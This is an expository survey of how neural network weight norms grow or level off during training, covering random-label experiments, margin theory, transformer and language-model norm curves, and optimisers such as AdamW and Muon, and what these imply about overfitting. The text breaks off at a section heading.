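# Weight-norm growth and its plateau in neural network training, and what they say about overfitting

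## Weight norms, margins and the question of overfitting

A neural network turns an input into an output using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts with small random weights and changes them step by step until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. The overall size of the weights, called the weight norm, usually grows quickly at first and then slowly or not at all.

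A network overfits when it matches its training examples, including their accidents and errors, and then predicts badly on new ones. Large weights let a network react sharply to small differences between inputs, so a network whose weights have stopped growing might no longer be able to fit the noise in its data. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) traces the puzzle behind this idea to a 1995 paper by Leo Breiman and a 1998 paper by Peter Bartlett, who already argued that the size of the weights matters more than their number.

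### Fitting random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used a simple experiment to cast serious doubt on the older explanation of overfitting, that a network has too many weights for the data. They trained a reduced version of the Inception image classifier, with 1,649,402 weights, on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly computes the error on a small random batch of examples and moves every weight a short way in the direction that lowers that error. The learning rate sets how far the weights move.

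Without the usual safeguards against overfitting, the network classified 100% of the training images and 85.75% of the test images correctly. Zhang and colleagues then replaced every training label with a random class and trained again. Training accuracy was still 100%, but test accuracy fell to 9.78%, about what guessing would achieve. On ImageNet, which has over a million training images in a thousand classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.2% of a set of random labels without being tuned for the task.

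So the network has enough capacity to memorise the entire data set, yet it predicts well when trained on true labels. Zhang and colleagues proved that even a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labels on n examples of d numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of the number in the Inception network.

Models with more weights can memorise more. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) measured the capacity of Transformer language models at 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter and found that it grows smoothly with model size. But the old argument is wrong to infer from this capacity that a model will actually overfit.

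### Capacity, and why a fixed ceiling will not do

The generalisation gap is the test error minus the training error. In the CIFAR-10 runs it was about 14 percentage points on true labels and 90 on random ones. Classical learning theory controls this gap through capacity, which describes how many arbitrary labellings of the data a set of functions can fit. A common measure is the empirical Rademacher complexity. Label n training inputs +1 or −1 by coin flips, find the function in the set H that agrees best with the coins, and average that agreement over many rounds of flipping:

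$$\hat{R}_n(H) = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \left[ \sup_{h \in H} \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sigma_i h(x_i) \right]$$

Here the σ's are the coin flips and h(x) is a function's output on input x. For functions with outputs between −1 and 1, a value near 0 means that no function in the set matches the coin flips much better than chance, so the gap between training and test error is small. If the value is near 1, almost any labels can be fit by some function in the set, and the theory gives no useful bound on the gap. Zhang and colleagues observe that their experiment comes close to measuring this quantity directly, and that the value is near 1.

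One reply is that SGD never reaches most of the functions a network could compute, so the capacity that counts is much smaller. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, explain why this does not work as it stands. The random-label runs also used SGD, and they fit the labels. If SGD could reach only a low-capacity set of functions, those runs would have failed to fit the labels and would have shown training error.

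This rules out a limit on weight norms that holds whatever the labels. A theory based on weight norms has to propose that true labels need only modest weights, that random labels need larger ones, and that SGD tends to stop near the smallest weights that fit the data.

### The low-norm proposal

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2014) made roughly this suggestion in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, two years before the random-label paper. They trained networks with a single hidden layer on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and kept adding hidden units. Thirty-two units were enough to bring the training error to zero. The test error kept falling as they added more, although by the classical account it should have risen. It also kept falling with network size when they randomised five per cent of the labels. They had used no penalty on the weights and had run the optimisation to convergence,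 so they guessed that the optimisation was "implicitly biasing us toward low-norm models". Implicit regularisation is the general name for a preference for some solutions that comes from the training procedure and not from a penalty in the loss.

Linear models give some reason to believe the guess. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) note in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks* that limiting the norm of a linear predictor is enough to bound its capacity, even with infinitely many weights, provided the inputs have bounded size. SGD on a linear model also finds small weights if it starts from zero. Each step adds a multiple of one training input to the weights, so the final weights are a linear combination of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits all the labels, and it has the smallest norm of all the solutions that do.

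Zhang and colleagues, who make this argument, also report a result that complicates it. On MNIST, the minimum-norm solution had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After they passed the images through a wavelet filter, the norm rose to 390 and the error fell to 0.6%. The filter changes the inputs, so the two norms are not directly comparable, and the result doesn't settle whether a lower norm is better among solutions for the same inputs. But it does show that a norm can't indicate test error without something to compare it to.

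Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, objects more generally that good generalization doesn't require SGD's bias toward particular solutions. He shows that a high-order polynomial with a penalty on its higher terms can fit pure noise and still behave sensibly on structured data. He also cites experiments in which researchers drew network weights at random until they found a set with low training loss, and the resulting networks were competitive with SGD-trained ones on test data. If good solutions outnumber bad ones, a low norm may accompany good prediction without causing it. Sterkenburg and colleagues object that the theorems involving norms apply to the set of all networks below some norm, and that they know of no theorem showing that a single network with small weights will predict well.

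### What a norm measures

Unless otherwise specified, the weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a single weight matrix, this is the Frobenius norm. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input vector. The two norms can differ greatly. For example, the 100-by-100 identity matrix has Frobenius norm 10 and spectral norm 1. Some theories instead use the distance from initialisation, which is the norm of the difference between the current weights and their random initial values.

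What a given norm implies depends on how the network uses its weights. Consider a two-layer network with one hidden unit, f(x) = v · max(0, ux), where max(0, ·) is the rectified linear unit (ReLU). With u = 3, v = 0.5 and x = 2, the hidden unit gives 6 and the output is 3. Doubling both weights raises the hidden unit's value to 12 and the output to 12, four times what it was. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by any positive c multiplies its output by c to the power L, for some fixed L. In this example, L is 2. Fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks without bias terms are homogeneous, with L equal to the number of layers, as Lyu and Li (2019) point out in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*.

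Doubling the weights changed the margin but not the predicted class, which depends only on the sign of the output. The margin is the score for the correct class minus the highest score for any other class. With a single output and labels of +1 and −1, it is the label times the output, so if the correct label is +1, the margin rose from 3 to 12. Dividing the margin by the norm to the power L removes the effect of scaling. Here that power is the squared norm, which rose from 9.25 to 37, so the normalised margin is 0.32 before and after. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and colleagues, 2017) argues that norms are informative about capacity only in relation to the scale of the output. Otherwise, dividing every weight by a thousand would make a network seem much simpler, even though it would make exactly the same mistakes as before.

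Even then, the Frobenius norm can change while the function stays the same. In the toy network, multiplying u by 10 and dividing v by 10 raises the norm from 3 to 30 without changing the function. This is why Neyshabur and colleagues also consider path norms, which are computed by multiplying the weights along each path from input to output and combining the products over all paths. These products don't change when one layer is scaled up and the next is scaled down by the same factor.

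Weights that feed into a normalisation layer can grow without changing the margins. Batch normalisation takes the values that a unit produces over a batch of examples, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. If the values for two examples are 1 and 3, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the layer passes on −1 and +1. Doubling the weights makes the values 2 and 6, with mean 4 and standard deviation 2, and the layer again passes on −1 and +1. The weights are called scale-invariant because rescaling them in this way leaves the network's outputs and margins unchanged.

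Capping the weight norm of a normalized layer does not reduce its capacity, because the layer can compute the same functions with small weights as with large ones. The norm does affect how fast the layer learns. *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization* (van Laarhoven, 2017) showed that under SGD the effective learning rate is the nominal rate divided by the squared norm, so doubling the weights makes the layer learn at a quarter of the speed.

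Doubling the norm therefore quadruples the margin in the toy ReLU network, while in the normalised layer it only slows training. Many modern networks contain both sorts of weights, and bias terms and skip connections break exact homogeneity in the rest. The total norm combines both sorts, so a plateau in it is hard to interpret without knowing which layers' norms stopped growing.

### Four kinds of plateau

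A flat curve is also hard to interpret without knowing why it is flat. Much depends on the loss, the quantity that SGD lowers. Classifiers mostly use cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. With two classes and margin m, it equals log(1 + e^(−m)). The toy network's loss was 0.049 at margin 3 and about 0.000006 at margin 12, and no finite margin brings it to zero. Once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly, scaling up its weights always lowers the loss further. Squared loss, the squared difference between output and target, reaches zero when the outputs equal the targets, which finite weights can achieve.

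Lyu and Li proved that in homogeneous networks trained with cross-entropy, the norm eventually grows like (log t)^(1/L), where t is training time and L is the number of layers. If a three-layer network followed this rate exactly, its norm would rise by 26% between step 1,000 and step 1,000,000, but by only 6% over the last nine-tenths of the run. On a plot with a linear time axis, this would look like a plateau, even though the norm would keep growing without limit.

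The weight norm can stop growing because the run ended or the learning rate fell close to zero. Most runs lower the learning rate during training, and once the weights barely move, the norm barely changes. Neyshabur and colleagues warned in 2017 that the final norm under cross-entropy is "mostly an indication of how far the optimization is allowed to progress", and that comparing the final norms of different optimisation methods is therefore meaningless.

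Weight norms can plateau because the weights reach a finite minimiser, where the loss cannot go lower and the gradient vanishes. Vardi (2022) explains in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* that, in linear regression with squared loss, gradient descent ends at the solution closest to the starting weights. Neyshabur and colleagues built a finite minimiser into their 2014 experiments by altering cross-entropy so that it drops to exactly zero once the margin reaches 13. This kind of plateau fits the low-norm proposal best, since the gradient no longer moves the weights.

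Weight decay shrinks all weights by a small fraction at every step, while gradient updates push the norm up. At some point the two effects cancel. Kosson, Messmer and Jaggi (2023), in *Rotational Equilibrium*, stress that this does not require the loss to have converged. A random walk with weight decay also settles at a steady norm. The weights keep changing direction the whole time, so a flat norm under weight decay doesn't show that the network has finished learning or memorising. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) studies grokking, in which a network begins to predict well long after it has fitted its training data. The norm rose throughout training without weight decay, but fell or settled at a lower level with it.

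Learning rate schedules can hide this balance, because the level at which the norm settles depends on the learning rate. *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better* (2026) describes a run with constant weight decay in which the norm fell by roughly 60% from its peak as the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak. When the decay coefficient shrank along with the learning rate, the norm stayed essentially flat. *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025) reproduced a similar late drop in a simple simulation, which suggests that the drop has little to do with what a network has learned.

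Whether the norm stops growing is a separate question from whether a plateau would limit overfitting. The norm can settle permanently at a value large enough to fit random labels, or keep growing slowly forever while the normalised margin improves.

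## What weight norms do in recorded training runs

### Image networks

Growth can slow down while the learning rate is still high. In *Train longer, generalize better*, Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017) trained ResNet44, a 44-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 using SGD with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous ones. Before the first cut in the learning rate, the weights' distance from initialisation grew in proportion to log t, where t is the number of updates. This held at every batch size tested, though the slope was steepest with 128 examples per batch.

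Under a log law, the weights move as far between steps 1,000 and 10,000 as they did between steps 100 and 1,000. The second half of a 10,000-step run adds only 7.5% of the total distance. The weight norm can look even flatter. If the initial weights have norm 30 and the network moves a distance of 10 at right angles to them, the norm rises only to 31.6, by Pythagoras's theorem.

To explain the logarithm, Hoffer and colleagues borrowed a model from statistical physics in which a particle wanders over a random landscape. The weights are the particle, and the loss is the height of the ground. On flat ground, random steps would carry the weights a distance proportional to √t. On rugged ground they have to cross barriers. If the typical difference in height between two points a distance d apart grows like d^(α/2), the barriers on a journey of length d are about that high. The time needed to cross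 a barrier grows exponentially with its height, so t grows like exp(d^(α/2)). Solving for the distance gives

$$d \sim (\log t)^{2/\alpha}$$

The measured curves match α = 2, which means that differences in loss should grow linearly with distance. To check this, Hoffer and colleagues sampled 1,000 points, each in a random direction and at a random distance of up to about 10 from the initial weights, and recorded the loss at each. The spread of the losses grew roughly linearly with distance. This is decent support, but the check only covers random directions around the starting point, which SGD doesn't follow. Hoffer and colleagues also point to later work that found log t growth in logistic regression on separable data, where the loss has no barriers, so a logarithmic curve alone can't confirm the random-walk model.

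"Train longer, generalize better" examines why networks trained with large batches predict worse. Raising the batch size from 128 to 4,096 lowered ResNet44's validation accuracy from 92.8% to 86.1%. A larger batch means fewer updates per pass through the data, and the large-batch network's weights had also moved less far from their initial values. A higher learning rate and a change to batch normalisation brought accuracy back to 90.5%. Accuracy reached 93.1% when the large-batch run was also given as many updates as the small-batch one. In these runs, networks whose weights moved further predicted better. This counts against the idea that growing weights cause overfitting, although the extra updates changed much more than the distance.

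In *SGD Converges to Global Minimum in Deep Learning via Star-Convex Path*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2019) tracked the weight norm past the point where the network fits its training data. They trained a fully connected network and variants of AlexNet and Inception on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy loss. They used plain SGD with a constant learning rate, without momentum, weight decay or batch normalisation. After the training loss came close to zero, the norm kept growing slowly, at a rate they call logarithmic. They attribute the slow growth to tiny updates, since the gradients are nearly zero by then. Because the learning rate was constant, learning-rate decay can't be the cause. But they report no fitted curve, and over a limited stretch of training, logarithmic growth is hard to distinguish from growth as a small power of training time.

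In the same runs, measuring distance from the final weights can make training look as if it is converging. Zhou and colleagues found that this distance shrank with every epoch, or pass through the data, and took the decrease as evidence that SGD approaches a global minimum. But every run ends at distance zero from its own last point, whether or not that point is a minimum. Cross-entropy also has no minimum at finite weights, so the growing norm fits a slow outward drift better than convergence.

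### T5 and the square root of time

The best-known norm curve for a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, shows no plateau. *Effects of Parameter Norm Growth During Transformer Training* (Merrill, Ramanujan and colleagues, 2020) studied 104 checkpoints, or saved copies of the weights, from the original training run of T5-base, a Google language model with 220 million weights. The norm of the encoder, the half of the model that reads the input, grew in proportion to √t, with an r² of 1.00. Norms grew faster in later layers than in earlier ones, but they grew in proportion to √t in every layer. At that rate, a norm rises by 41% over the second half of a run. Merrill and colleagues also trained smaller transformers, with 38 million weights, on two small text collections, and the norm grew in every one.

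They also compared the direction of T5's weights at each checkpoint with the direction at the previous one. The cosine similarity quickly approached 1, and they concluded that the direction converges. But a random walk in many dimensions shows the same pattern without converging. Its norm also grows like √t, and consecutive checkpoints become more alike because each step is small relative to the accumulated norm. The cosine similarity between the weights at steps t and 2t nevertheless stays at about 0.71, no matter how large t is. The T5 comparison therefore shows that the direction of the weights changed more and more slowly, but doesn't establish that it converged.

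Why √t? Merrill and colleagues compared two explanations. Both assume that the length of an update is roughly the learning rate times the norm, which they derive from a proof that transformers without bias terms are approximately homogeneous. T5's learning rate fell like 1/√t. If every update points in the same direction as the weights, the norm N obeys

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = \frac{N}{\sqrt{t}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \sim e^{2\sqrt{t}}$$

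This is far faster than the observed growth. If every update is at right angles to the weights, Pythagoras's theorem says that the squared norm grows by the squared length of the update:

$$\frac{d(N^2)}{dt} = \frac{N^2}{t}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \sim \sqrt{t}$$

The measurements suggest that the updates were roughly perpendicular to the weights. The cosine between the two rose to about 0.15 early in training and then fell to near zero. The length of the updates should have stayed constant, and it increased only slightly.

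A near-zero cosine between the weights and the update is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the norm is 100 times the length of an update, a cosine of 0.01 adds twice as much to the squared norm as the perpendicular part does. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, while T5's developers used AdaFactor, which adapts the step size for each weight. And the square root comes from T5's learning rate schedule. With a constant learning rate, the same equation would give exponential growth. Merrill and colleagues expect the growth to depend heavily on the schedule, so √t shouldn't be taken as a law for transformers in general.

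In a preliminary test of weight decay, they trained small transformers for one epoch with many combinations of learning rate and decay coefficient. They used AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, which scales each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients and applies weight decay separately. They report that the norm still grew at a decay coefficient of 0.01, the default in the PyTorch software library, while large values stopped the growth. They also place the threshold for stopping growth between 0.001 and 0.01, which is hard to reconcile with growth at 0.01. One epoch on a small data set gives weight decay little time to act, and recent language-model runs often use a coefficient of 0.1.

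### Saturation

Merrill and colleagues argue that norm growth pushes transformers towards a simpler, "saturated" form. A transformer contains attention heads, which score how relevant each position in a text is and turn the scores into proportions that add up to 1. Scores of 2 and 1 become 73% and 27%. If larger weights raise the scores to 20 and 10, the first position gets 99.995%. In the limit, the head attends only to the highest-scoring position, or averages over several that tie. The saturated version of a network is what remains when all its weights are multiplied by a constant c and c goes to infinity:

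$$sf(x; \theta) = \lim_{c \to \infty} f(x; c\,\theta)$$

They proved that a network approaches its saturated version if all its weights grow without limit at the same rate. Saturation can reduce a network's expressive power. An LSTM, an older kind of language network, can be built to keep a stack in memory, which helps with nested structures such as brackets within brackets, but a saturated LSTM can do little more than count. The limits of saturated transformers were not fully understood in 2020.

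One way to measure a model's saturation is to multiply its weights by 1,000 and compare its internal representations before and after. Among four pretrained language models, the cosine similarity in the final layer was at least 0.9 for T5 and XLNet and 0.65 for RoBERTa, and BERT was less saturated than the others. Models with random weights scored near zero, except for T5. The small transformers reached 1.00. In those trained on newspaper text, most attention heads either attended to about one position or spread their attention evenly over all the positions available to them.

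If this is right, growing weights make a network simpler, the opposite of the low-norm proposal. But the capacity in question is the ability to recognise formal languages, and losing some of it doesn't necessarily make random labels harder to fit. Scaling up the weights of a homogeneous ReLU classifier, for example, doesn't change the classes it predicts, so it still fits any random labels it had memorised. The comparison with untrained models also can't show that norm growth caused the saturation, because training changes the weights in many other ways.

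### Language models with weight decay

In recent language models the norm often rises and then falls. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II*, Wen, Dang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 1.2 billion weights using AdamW and recorded the norms of the attention query, key and value matrices in all 32 layers. The norms climbed quickly while the learning rate rose during a short warm-up, then shrank as the learning rate fell along a cosine curve. When runs with and without weight decay shared a schedule, the norm kept growing in the run without weight decay, which also ended with the higher validation loss.

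In another comparison, the second run used twice the learning rate of the first (0.004 instead of 0.002) and half the decay coefficient (0.1 instead of 0.2). The two training loss curves were nearly identical, but the norms of the query and key matrices in the plotted layer were about twice as large in the second run. The models normalise queries and keys, so the size of these matrices has almost no effect on the output. Using these norms to judge the risk of overfitting would therefore rank two nearly equivalent models far apart.

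Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, give a more detailed record, from a model with 1.6 billion weights that saw 400 billion tokens, or pieces of words, without repeating a document. They used AdamW with a decay coefficient of 0.1 and logged norms every 100 steps. The curves differ from one part of the model to another:

- The query and key norms stopped growing somewhere between 120 and 180 billion tokens.
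- The value norms kept growing throughout, ever more slowly, and grew most in the later layers.
- The input embedding, the table that turns tokens into vectors, stopped growing at about 250 billion tokens.
- The output matrix, which turns vectors back into scores for tokens, peaked near 100 billion tokens and then shrank.

A single norm for the whole model would have combined the four curves into one whose shape depended on which matrices were largest.

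Weight growth also varies with model size. *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions* (2026) covers checkpoints of Pythia, a family of open language models trained on the same data in the same order for the same number of steps. It reports a fitted scale for the typical size of the weights in a matrix, rather than a norm. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, the scale for the matrices at the output of attention peaked near step 10,000 and then fell by 46%. In models with 160 million to a billion weights, it peaked near the same step and then fell moderately or stayed almost flat. In the model with 6.9 billion weights, it was still rising at the last checkpoint.

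*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) comes closest to connecting these curves with overfitting. It compares two kinds of billion-weight model: ordinary ones, which predict the next token, and diffusion models, which learn to fill in masked tokens. Each kind was trained with and without weight decay, either on 96 billion different tokens or on one billion tokens repeated 96 times. Removing weight decay consistently raised the norm, but it made the validation loss much worse in only one of the four settings, the ordinary model on repeated data. Diffusion models on repeated data were largely unaffected, and with fresh data both kinds converged faster without decay. So a larger norm can accompany overfitting but doesn't reliably produce it.

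### Muon and AdamW

Muon, a newer optimiser for weight matrices, adjusts each update so that all its directions have equal strength. This makes the update's size independent of the gradient's, so small gradients don't slow norm growth as they did in the image networks of Zhou and colleagues.

*Does Your Optimizer Care How You Normalize?* (Abouzeid, 2026) reports that Muon grew weights about 2.2 times faster than AdamW in models with a billion weights. That figure is the ratio of the norms of the last layer's fully connected weights at step 950 of 1,000 (155.8 with Muon and 69.6 with AdamW), not the ratio of their growth rates. If the weights started with the software's default standard deviation of 0.02, a matrix of the size used there (2,048 by 5,632) would have had a norm of about 68 before training. AdamW would then have barely increased the norm, and Muon's increase would have been far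 more than 2.2 times as large.

The AdamW and Muon runs also differed in weight decay and learning rate. AdamW had a decay coefficient of 0.1 and Muon had none, but this can't explain much, because at AdamW's learning rate of 0.0003, decay could shrink the weights by at most 3% in 1,000 steps. The learning rates probably matter more. Glentis, Li and Hong (2026), in *MuonGS*, trained a model with 160 million weights using Muon without decay and raised the learning rate 16-fold. The learning rate divided by the weight norm, summed over training, rose only from 0.165 to 0.190, so the norm must have been about 14 times as large on average. With weight decay, the same sum grew with the learning rate.

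Abouzeid's runs also show that a larger norm can accompany either better or worse predictions. His models replaced the usual normalisation with a function that squashes each value into a fixed range. With one such function, based on tanh, Muon's weights were twice as large as AdamW's, but its validation loss was lower (3.54 against 4.20). With another, based on the error function erf, the ratio of norms was similar, but Muon's loss was slightly higher (4.29 against 4.19). The error function flattens out sooner than tanh, and in the last layer Muon's larger weights pushed 83% of the values onto its flat ends, compared with 10% under AdamW. This saturation hurt the model's predictions by making many different inputs indistinguishable.

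### Which curves really level off

The logarithmic curves for image networks have no plateau. They look flat on a linear time axis but rise in a straight line on a logarithmic one. The value norms in OPEN-1B and the largest Pythia model were still growing when training ended. For Muon, 1,000 steps are too few to tell how the norms would have changed with more training.

The query and key norms in OPEN-1B stopped growing partway through training. According to the published schedule, the learning rate was then still between 62% and 81% of its peak and more than half of the run remained, so the end of training can't explain the plateau. The model kept learning, and its loss on held-out text fell from 2.65 at 150 billion tokens to 2.58 at the end of the run.

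It is harder to tell why the input embedding's norm stopped growing. Donaghy and colleagues exempted the embedding from weight decay, so decay can't be the reason. The learning rate had fallen to about 38% of its peak by the time growth stopped, and only a run at a constant rate could show whether the norm would have stopped growing anyway. The declines in the 1.2-billion-parameter model and the smallest Pythia model followed the falling learning rate, so those curves don't show a level at which the weight norms would have settled.

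| Setting | Measured quantity | Shape of the curve | Did it level off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet44 on CIFAR-10, SGD with momentum (Hoffer and colleagues) | Distance from initialisation | Proportional to log t | No, but looks flat on a linear axis |
| Three image networks on CIFAR-10, plain SGD (Zhou and colleagues) | Weight norm after training loss nears zero | Roughly log t | No, but looks flat on a linear axis |
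| T5-base, AdaFactor (Merrill and colleagues) | Weight norm of the encoder | Proportional to √t | No |
| 1.2-billion model, AdamW with decay (Wen and colleagues) | Query, key and value norms | Rise in warm-up, then fall | No, they follow the learning rate |
| OPEN-1B, AdamW with decay (Donaghy and colleagues) | Query and key norms | Growth stops at 120–180 billion tokens | Yes |
| OPEN-1B, AdamW with decay | Value norms | Ever slower growth | Not before the run ended |
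| OPEN-1B, AdamW, matrix exempt from decay | Input embedding norm | Growth stops near 250 billion tokens | Yes, while the learning rate was falling |
| Pythia, 70 million weights (*A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*) | Fitted scale of attention-output weights | Peaks near step 10,000, then falls 46% | No, it falls with the learning rate |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion weights | Fitted scale of attention-output weights | Still rising at the last checkpoint | Not before the run ended |
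| Billion-weight model, Muon without decay (Abouzeid) | Norm of fully connected weights, last layer | 2.2 times AdamW's norm at step 950 | Run too short to tell |

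## Why norms keep growing without weight decay

Zhou and colleagues attribute the slow growth of the weights in their image networks to tiny gradients. A model with a single weight w shows why tiny gradients slow the growth but never stop it. If the model has one training example, with input 1 and label +1, its margin is w and the slope of the cross-entropy loss is −1/(1 + e^w). This slope gets closer to zero as w grows, but it is negative for every w.

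Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, which makes training time t continuous and the algebra easier. Starting from w = 0, it gives

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = \frac{1}{1+e^{w}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad e^{w} + w = t + 1$$

The weight is about 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000. Every tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3.

The weight norm keeps growing only if the model can fit its data. Suppose there are four examples with input 1, three with label +1 and one with label −1. No weight w classifies all four correctly, and the logistic loss has its minimum at w = log 3, or about 1.1. Under gradient flow, w converges to that value.

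### Linear classifiers

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, extended the one-weight result to linear classifiers with any number of weights, provided some weight vector classifies every training example correctly. Moving the weights in the direction of such a vector raises every example's margin, which lowers every term of the loss, so the gradient can't be zero at any finite weights. But gradient descent with a small enough learning rate drives the gradient to zero, which is possible only if the weights grow without limit.

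They also worked out where the weights go:

$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Its direction is that of the maximum-margin separator, the boundary farthest from the nearest training examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost every data set and otherwise grows no faster than log log t. If the nearest examples lie at distance γ from the boundary, ŵ has length 1/γ, so the weight norm grows like (log t)/γ.

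The loss contains no maximum-margin term, but training still approaches the maximum margin because of how the gradient changes as the weights grow. Once margins are large, an example's loss is close to e^(−margin), and so is the strength of its pull on the weights. If two examples have margins of 1 and 2 when the weight vector has length 1, the first pulls about 2.7 times as hard as the second. If the weight vector grows to length 10 in the same direction, the margins become 10 and 20, and the first example pulls about 22,000 times as hard. Eventually almost the whole gradient comes from the examples nearest the boundary, known as support vectors.

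From then on, each update is a positive combination of support vectors. Because the weights grow without limit, these updates outweigh the starting weights and everything the classifier learned earlier. The maximum-margin separator is the only separator that is a positive combination of its own support vectors, so norm growth leads training to prefer it. If the norm stopped at 1, the easier of the two examples would still account for more than a quarter of the update.

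The direction of the weights converges slowly. Its distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks like 1/log t, while the training loss falls like 1/t. Training for 1,000,000 steps instead of 1,000 cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction. Soudry and colleagues suggest that this slow convergence is why training can still help long after the training error has reached zero.

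The same formula predicts a false sign of overfitting. If the maximum-margin separator gets even one validation example wrong, larger weights make the classifier more confident in the mistake, and the validation loss grows like log t. Soudry and colleagues saw this in a convolutional network that they trained on CIFAR-10 with SGD, momentum and a constant learning rate:

| Epoch | Norm of the last layer | Training error | Validation loss | Validation error |
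|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 13.6 | 4% | 0.52 | 12.4% |
| 400 | 20.3 | 0.07% | 0.77 | 9.1% |
| 4,000 | 27.5 | 0% | 1.18 | 8.9% |

The network overfitted badly as measured by validation loss, but its classifications kept improving. Most of that improvement came before epoch 400. In the remaining 3,600 epochs, the norm grew by 36% and the validation error fell by only 0.2 percentage points. The run is good evidence that a growing norm needn't harm classification, but weak evidence that the extra training helps.

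### Homogeneous networks

Lyu and Li proved a similar result for deep networks under three conditions. The network must be homogeneous, the loss must have an exponential tail (as cross-entropy does), and the training loss must at some point fall low enough to guarantee that every training example is classified correctly. Their proof covers ReLU networks only under gradient flow. For gradient descent with ordinary steps, it requires the network's output to vary smoothly with its weights.

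The growth rate follows from homogeneity. Suppose the weights keep a fixed direction with normalised margin γ. At norm N the margin is then γN^L, and with a single example and the exponential loss e^(−margin), gradient flow gives

$$\frac{dN}{dt} = L\gamma N^{L-1} e^{-\gamma N^{L}}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \approx \left(\frac{\log t}{\gamma}\right)^{1/L}$$

As in the one-weight model, the margin grows roughly like log t. The norm is proportional to the L-th root of the margin, so it grows much more slowly.

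With five layers, the norm grows by a factor of the fifth root of 2, or 15%, between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000, compared with 26% for three layers. Over the same period, the margin doubles from about 6.9 to 13.8 and the loss falls about a thousandfold, even though the norm seems to plateau. With 50 layers, the norm would rise by only 1.4% while the margin still doubled.

The direction of the weights changes during this time too, and Lyu and Li proved that it changes for the better. The normalised margin itself can dip briefly, because it depends on whichever training example is currently the worst. They therefore track a smoothed version, which for the exponential loss is

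$$\tilde{\gamma} = \frac{\log(1/\mathcal{L})}{N^{L}}$$

where 𝓛 is the loss summed over the training examples. With n examples, it lies below the true normalised margin by at most (log n)/N^L, a gap that vanishes as the norm grows. To show that it never falls, they split each movement of the weights into a part along the weights, which changes the norm, and a part at right angles, which changes the direction. The first part can't lower the smoothed margin and the second always raises it.

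A margin that only rises must approach a limit, but that limit may not be the largest margin the network could achieve. Lyu and Li proved that any limiting direction is a stationary point of the maximum-margin problem, meaning that it satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Roughly, no small change of direction improves the smallest margin to first order. Only the maximum-margin separator meets these conditions in a linear classifier, but worse solutions can also meet them in a deep network, and Lyu and Li point out that it is easy to construct cases where gradient descent ends at one. For deep linear networks, which have several weight matrices but no ReLUs, Ji and Telgarsky (2018) proved in *Gradient descent aligns the layers of deep linear networks* that the product of the matrices does converge to the maximum-margin direction.

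Lyu and Li trained a convolutional network on MNIST at a constant learning rate. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin had reached about 0.00018 and was still rising. When they instead raised the learning rate as the loss fell, the margin reached about 0.0012 and the training loss dropped below 10^(−800). This suggests that the margin grows slowly in ordinary training because the gradients shrink and the learning rate isn't raised to compensate, rather than because of any limit in the network. The normalised margin also kept rising in a network with bias terms, which the theorem doesn't cover.

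### Convergence in direction

Lyu and Li left open whether the direction of the weights converges, and they constructed a smooth homogeneous function on which the weights circle forever. Ji and Telgarsky (2020), in *Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning*, ruled this out for networks built from linear, convolutional, ReLU and max-pooling layers. They proved that under gradient flow the normalised weights travel a finite distance and so converge, as does the normalised margin of each training example. A network's predicted classes can therefore stop changing while its norm goes to infinity.

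Their theorem does not cover networks with biases or skip connections, but in their CIFAR-10 experiments the margins converged in DenseNet, which has both, as well as in a version of AlexNet that fits the theory.

If the gradients also vary smoothly enough, the downhill direction and the weights end up pointing the same way, so updates late in training mostly make the weights longer. In T5, however, Merrill and colleagues found that updates were almost perpendicular to the weights and that the norm grew like √t. The theorems are consistent with this result because they apply only once a network classifies all its training examples correctly, and a language model comes nowhere near that on a large body of text. The norm growth in T5 therefore needs another explanation.

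Weight norms also grow in normalised layers, but only because training takes steps of finite length, not because larger margins reduce the loss. These layers are scale-invariant, so the gradient has no component along their weights, and gradient flow would keep their norm constant.

### Normalised weights as complexity control

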